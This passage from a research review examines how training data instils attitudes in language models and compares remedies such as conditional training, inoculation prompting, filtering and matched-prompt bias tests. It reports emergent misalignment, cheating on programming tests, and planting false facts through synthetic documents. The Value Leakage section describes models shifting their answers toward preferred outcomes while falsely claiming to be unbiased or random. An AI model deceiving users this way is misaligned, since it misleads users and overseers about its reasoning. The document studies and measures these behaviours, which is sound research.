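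Attribution in a prompt does affect models' moral judgments. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a view on a moral dilemma and varied whom the prompt attributed it to. Models stuck to the view more often when it was presented as their own earlier judgment than when it was attributed to another AI, although the effect was much weaker in newer models.

A model can also repeat loaded wording without the fact it came with. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had made more than 180 arrests for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, often without the false number, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. When the researchers kept the misleading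 wording but gave the number as 24, models still wrote about arrests. "Arrested for arson" is a claim as well as a loaded phrase, but the result suggests that a model may repeat a hostile article's story even if the article's figures are corrected before training.

### Making an attitude depend on a label

Labels can work if the model learns what distinguishes one label from another and sees the right one when people use it. In conditional training, developers put a marker before each piece of text and choose the marker they want when they generate new text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier to mark each sentence in the training data as good or bad according to its toxicity. If cᵢ is the marker and xᵢ the sentence, the loss is

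L = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ, xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁)

A model trained on text marked as good or bad still learns from toxic text, but associates it with the bad marker. When the researchers began the prompt with the good marker, the model's writing had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The models had only 124 million parameters, and the same classifier assigned the markers and measured the results. Low toxicity doesn't show that a model has rejected the attitudes in the text marked as bad.

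More recent work has extended the approach. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning marker only in unsafe text, then steers the model away from continuations likely to contain the marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies how early such measures begin. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model whose pretraining text carried tags for content type, language, domain and source.

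In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web domain before its text during training. Putting Wikipedia's domain at the start of a prompt then made the trained model's writing less toxic. Scrambled domains also worked as training tags, apparently because they still grouped documents by source. A label can therefore work without meaning anything to the model beforehand, and a plain-English warning can fail even though the model understands it.

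A simple "opinion" tag might be too crude. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that tags placed before the text made pretraining more efficient only when they were fine-grained. Models may also come to depend on tags. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that tagged training made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. A model trained with source labels might similarly be slower to recognise unlabelled partisan writing.

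Labels can also influence how much a model learns from a text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), models were first trained on definitions with two different tags, only one of which marked definitions that helped to predict other text. The models then learned more from new definitions with that tag. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that replacing invented institutions in their documents with famous ones did not affect how much models believed the claims. A source that looks authoritative may not have more influence unless the model has learned in training that the source is useful.

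It is harder to make a model believe a claim only when a label is present. Slocum and colleagues put a short tag before their synthetic documents and excluded the tag from the loss. Without the tag, the model seldom brought up the false fact in unrelated conversations, but it still treated the fact as true when asked.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) came closer to making belief itself depend on a tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the relevant fact. They also trained it on ordinary answers with an empty tag or no tag. When the tag contained a new false fact, the trained model acted on that fact without citing the tag in 86% of simple tests, compared with 9% for the original model. These beliefs held up less well when challenged than beliefs taught by training on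 a single fact.

Later training can also weaken the connection between a label and what a model learned under it. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on text labeled with web domains scored 28.8% on difficult science questions when the prompts didn't include a domain. A model that spent the last tenth of its training on text without domains scored 44.1%. Developers want knowledge to become available without its label, but if attitudes do too, a hostile view of the Harrow Dam learned under a label could reappear after further training without labels.

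## Methods for limiting and detecting unwanted lessons

Developers can use inoculation prompting instead of labelling a text. They put a request for the trait they don't want the model to learn before each training answer, then leave the request out when people use the trained model. Two groups published the method under the same name in October 2025.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to school maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, both habits appeared in the model's answers to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction to use capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

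The same method was also tested against emergent misalignment, using three datasets. One contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset still made the model give some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, whereas training on popular tastes did not. Starting each training example with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment from all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow lessons, including the unpopular tastes.

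In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a link between a subject and an attitude. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews reversed this link, so a model that relied on it would score badly. Telling the model about the link during training recovered most of the accuracy lost compared with a model trained on reviews without the link. Instructions that named the wrong subject, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

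In another of their experiments, a model learned from Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive. For four of the five requests tried, asking for abuse during training made the model less abusive than asking for politeness only at test time. The model's replies also became slightly more persuasive, although the AI judge may simply have preferred politer writing.

### Why a request can prevent learning

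Training changes a model less when the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. If the correct token has probability p, the loss pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. For a Spanish word with a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

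Tan and colleagues tested this account by giving a model a new expectation. They first taught Qwen2.5 7B to speak German when prompted with "You are Alice" and Spanish when prompted with "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish with the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model speak German with the Bob prompt too. In a similar experiment with capital letters, the Alice prompt was much less effective.

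Wichers and colleagues express the idea as a formula:

change in the trait without the request = k × (level in the training answers − level the request already produces)

Here k measures how fully a change learned with the request carries over to prompts without it. Suppose the training answers score 80 out of 100 for sycophancy and the request alone brings the model to 70. If k is 1, training with the request raises the model's ordinary sycophancy by 10 points. Training without the request would raise it by 70 points if the model started at 10. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

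The formula implies that the best request is the one that produces the unwanted trait most strongly before training. This held to some extent in four comparisons, where the correlation between how strongly a request produced the trait before training and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But it failed for the base model Qwen 2 7B. None of the requests to cheat on programming tests made the model cheat before training, so the formula implies they should have had no effect, but they reduced cheating after training. Perhaps the model learned to follow the requests during training.

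### Where inoculation fails

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait under prompts that don't ask for it. Tan and colleagues' model behaved well with no instruction but gave some misaligned answers when told "You write secure code". This suggests that the model learned the trait but expresses it only in certain contexts, which reduced pressure to learn the trait would not explain by itself.

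Inoculation can also suppress traits that developers want. In GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish weakened the learned habit of writing in capitals, but this did not happen in Qwen. The effect was clearer when Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning either trait, probably because playful answers tend to be warm. Hostility towards the Harrow Dam could similarly be tied to concern for the villagers, so asking for hostility might remove both.

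Small changes of wording matter too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model from sycophancy far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Developers also have to know which trait they want to prevent, which is feasible for a small dataset about one dam but much harder for a pretraining corpus containing attitudes to millions of things.

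### Keeping some examples free of the request

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody has asked for the unwanted trait. Their solution, stratified inoculation, uses a small set of clean examples that have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one.

The researchers tested stratified inoculation on six pairs of traits. For each pair, they prepared about 5,000 questions with two answers each, one showing both traits and a clean one showing only the wanted trait. They assumed that a developer could identify clean answers to just 5% of the questions, or 250. The method repeats these 250 examples until they fill 25% of the training positions, so the model sees each one about five times. The other 75% show both traits and carry the usual request.

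The clean examples have varied prompts. Some are neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and some are irrelevant, such as a remark about how long honey keeps. Others describe the opposite of the unwanted trait, or quote the request and tell the model not to follow it. Ordinary inoculation, the main comparison, uses the same 250 clean examples once each and puts the request before every example.

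The table gives scores from 0 to 100, averaged over three training runs. Leakage is the level of the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for it, and its 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, all answers clean | Wanted trait, ordinary / stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / sycophancy | 50.7 (44.9–56.4) | 25.3 (20.8–30.1) | 21.2 | 93.6 / 95.4 |
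| French / capital letters | 31.1 (22.2–42.7) | 5.2 (3.2–7.2) | 2.7 | 52.9 / 71.2 |
| Stating its confidence / poetic style | 21.0 (16.3–26.1) | 14.1 (10.3–18.3) | 17.1 | 67.9 / 81.0 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 (57.0–68.2) | 31.6 (25.8–37.8) | 30.1 | 76.7 / 83.0 |
| Technical terms / reckless financial advice | 79.1 (74.3–83.4) | 28.6 (22.1–36.8) | 3.9 | 87.9 / 80.1 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 (67.7–78.0) | 29.7 (25.6–34.3) | 19.7 | 82.9 / 90.2 |

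Average leakage fell from 53 to 22, compared with 16 for models trained on clean answers to all the questions. The reduction was statistically significant for every pair. The original models were already somewhat sycophantic and gave some bad medical advice, so some of the remaining leakage did not come from training.

The effect on the wanted traits was less consistent. Five of the six scores rose, but the increases for self-introductions and historical context could be due to chance. The sixth, use of technical terms, fell by 7.8 points (interval 6.6 to 8.9).

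In further comparisons that used each clean example only once, replacing the request on those examples with a single neutral prompt reduced average leakage from 53 to 43. Using varied prompts instead reduced it to 35, and repeating the clean examples as well reduced it to 22. Repetition also left less room for examples of the unwanted trait, which may explain part of the drop from 35 to 22.

Stratified inoculation also reduced broader misalignment. Among models trained on reckless financial advice, 12.6% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful after stratified inoculation, compared with 28.5% after ordinary inoculation. But the 12.6% figure counts only answers that were coherent enough, which were about 36% of the stratified models' answers.

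The clean examples must be free of the unwanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced about 12 of the 250 with answers that had the trait, leakage rose by 7.3 points (6.0 to 8.5). Replacing half raised it to 59, higher than under ordinary inoculation. Leaving clean answers among the examples with the request made little difference. Developers should therefore discard any example that looks doubtful.

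### How close these traits are to a fact with an attitude

The pair with poetic style comes closest to the Harrow Dam articles in that its two versions differed mainly in manner. A language model rewrote each poetic answer as plain prose, with instructions to keep its claims. But a poetic style is not a judgment, and this pair also showed the smallest gain.

The pair with historical context combines a fact with an attitude. One answer notes that competitive records helped popularise freediving, then tells a nervous beginner to dive deeper each time without worrying much about safety. However, the wanted trait was mentioning history, and the researchers did not test whether the model retained the facts in its training text. In the financial and medical pairs, the unwanted trait was bad advice, which is closer to a false claim than to an attitude.

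None of the three studies of inoculation tested whether a model can learn a fact while ignoring a moral judgment attached to it. To test this, researchers could train a model on hostile articles about the dam, paired with a request for hostility, then ask it to give the dam's opening date and to judge the dam. They would also need to try several attitudes at once. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used one unwanted trait at a time, and they knew which answers were free of it because they had built the dataset. All three studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether inoculation would work in pretraining.

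### Filtering and rewriting

Developers can also change the text itself, most simply by removing the examples they don't want, but models can learn far less when few clean examples remain. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' comparisons, models trained once on only the 250 clean examples leaked about as much as those with stratified inoculation, but scored 40 instead of 83 for historical context. For technical terms they scored 34 instead of 80, below the original model's 49.

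Repeating the 250 examples twenty times worked much better. Leakage fell below that of stratified inoculation, and the models improved 91% as much on the wanted traits as models trained on fully clean data, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation. Filtering followed by repetition is therefore a serious alternative, but 287 of the financial models' 600 answers were too garbled to score.

Filtering can also work in pretraining, at least for knowledge. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that filtering pretraining data gave open models safeguards that were hard to tamper with. But attitudes are harder to find in data than subjects are, and in the phantom transfer experiments an attitude survived filtering.

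A filter for loaded language could also remove a lot of moral knowledge. Survivors of a massacre describe it in terms of horror and guilt, while the officials who ordered it may have written dry reports. A model trained only on the reports would learn the dates and numbers but miss much of the evidence about what the victims suffered and why people condemned the massacre.

Rewriting keeps more of the content. In five of the six pairs, GPT-5.4-mini produced the clean answers by rewriting the originals, with instructions to preserve everything unrelated to the unwanted trait. Training on the full set of clean answers gave the lowest average leakage in the main comparison, but it required rewriting thousands of answers and automatically discarding those that were incoherent or had changed too much.

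Even checked rewrites may keep some of the attitude. The safer version of the freediving answer still opens its advice by saying the trick is "not to overcomplicate it". Models trained on the clean sports answers scored 26.7 for dangerous advice under a standard prompt, compared with 16.1 for the original model. The rewriting model can also add its own tone, as the models that wrote the compassion documents may have done.

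Neutral wording can change the facts as well. "Murdered" is harsher than "killed", but it also means that the killing was intentional and unlawful. If a rewriting model turns "the police drove the villagers out" into "the villagers relocated", it removes the coercion along with the blame. It would be safer to instruct the model to replace a judgment only where the text gives no reason for it, and to spell out any fact that a loaded word implies.

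### Balancing and adding context

Another approach is to keep the hostile articles and add admiring ones with the same facts. The experiment with gender-reversed sentences partly supports this, though the additions made the corpus much larger. Balance is most useful before a preference forms, because balanced preference data often failed to remove preferences a model already had.

If a corpus contains equal praise and criticism of a dam, its effect would depend on how the model learns. If the model only associates the dam with the words around it, the praise and criticism should roughly cancel out. If it also infers who is speaking, it may learn that some writers love the dam and others hate it, then favor whichever view the user's wording suggests. A test that uses only neutral questions would miss this.

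Balance also does moral harm when one side is right. Equal amounts of praise and condemnation for slavery would push a model toward treating the morality of slavery as an open question. The wording would also no longer provide evidence that slavery was harmful. Developers would have to make a moral judgment about which disagreements deserve balance.

Adding context to harmful material loses the least information, since the original text stays in the corpus. A hostile article could come with an explanation of who wrote it, how the dam affected them, and which accusations other sources confirm. Tan and colleagues cite *Safety Pretraining* and earlier work on conditional training as evidence that descriptions added during pretraining can improve alignment. But warnings often fail, as did the documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. An explanation is probably more likely to work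 if it gives the model a reason for the judgment, as in the cheese experiment, than if it only tells the model to be careful.

These studies don't compare filtering, rewriting, balancing and added context on the same loaded text. Such a comparison would have to measure moral knowledge as well as leakage, for example by testing whether the model still recognises a well-documented atrocity as wrong and can explain why.

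### Matched prompts

Whichever method developers use, they need to check whether an attitude still affects the model's answers. They can ask the same question many times in two versions that differ only in a feature that should not matter. If the answers differ systematically, the feature influenced them, whatever the model says about its reasons.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Value Leakage* to study how models' values affect practical answers. In their main test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a bet depends on the answer. In one version, an estimate above a certain threshold sends money to a good cause and any other estimate sends it to a bad cause. The other version swaps the causes.

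The threshold is the model's own median estimate when the prompt doesn't mention a bet. An unbiased model should therefore land on the good side about half the time. If p is the share of estimates that do, averaged over both versions, then

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

A model that helps the good cause in 90% of cases has a bias of 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a bias of roughly 0.8. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the frontier models, at 0.16.

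The bias was as high or nearly as high when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked, so it doesn't have to come from a concern for charity. The models may have been trying to spare the user embarrassment, which is a different value.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Users can look for bias in the reasoning that many recent models write before answering, but that reasoning doesn't always state the bias openly. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million. Along the way, the model wrote that 48 million was its "honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". Qwen3.6, by contrast, openly wrote that it should aim for the good side.

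A single estimate can't prove bias, because an unbiased model would also favor the good cause half the time. Betley and colleagues therefore calculated how many answers must have been biased, then assumed that as many of these as possible came without a claim to be unbiased. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates help the good cause, which implies that 80 were biased and the other 20 split evenly. If the model admits a bias, mentions a possible one or doesn't raise the matter in 30 of the 90, at most 30 of the biased answers can be among them. The model must then have falsely claimed to be unbiased in at least 50 answers.

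By this measure, false denials accounted for a large share of the bias in Claude models. The reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 disclosed much of their bias, but models' final answers mostly left it out. For most closed models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. They found that the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 was less candid than the summaries.

A model that denies that the bet is affecting it may be trying to be accurate but unable to detect the effect. That explanation is less convincing in another test, where users asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. The models usually presented their choices as random, but GPT-5.5's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with its earlier ratings of the activities. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model could use a clock as a source of random digits, because it often decided what the digits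 meant after seeing them. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

Values can also affect which evidence a model presents. In a third test, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer and asked for relevant research. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape their work, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Each citation could be accurate, so a user who saw only one answer would be unlikely to notice the pattern. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in its reasoning 58% of the time when Anthropic had made the offer, but most other models almost never did so in either case.

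These results don't fairly rank companies, because Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models and a model with no bias may simply have no preference about the outcome. More importantly, the study tests how values affect answers, not where the values came from. The researchers did not train any models to test their suggestion that models learn in training to weigh some values against users' instructions and then do so where they shouldn't.

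Hiding an irrelevant feature can reduce the bias it causes. When coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models, they favoured those labelled with stronger models, although one model had written all the answers. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. A vaguer request for a fair assessment worked for Claude Code but not for OpenAI's Codex.

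The same approach could reveal a learned attitude to the Harrow Dam. Researchers could write two prompts that differ only in the dam's name, one using its own name and the other an invented one. Each would state the dam's costs, its benefits and the number of displaced households, then ask whether building it was right. A harsher verdict under the dam's own name would show that the name matters but not why, because the model might remember a harm that the prompt left out. To trace the difference to the tone of the training text, researchers would still need the copies of the model trained on hostile, admiring and neutral text in the decisive experiment.
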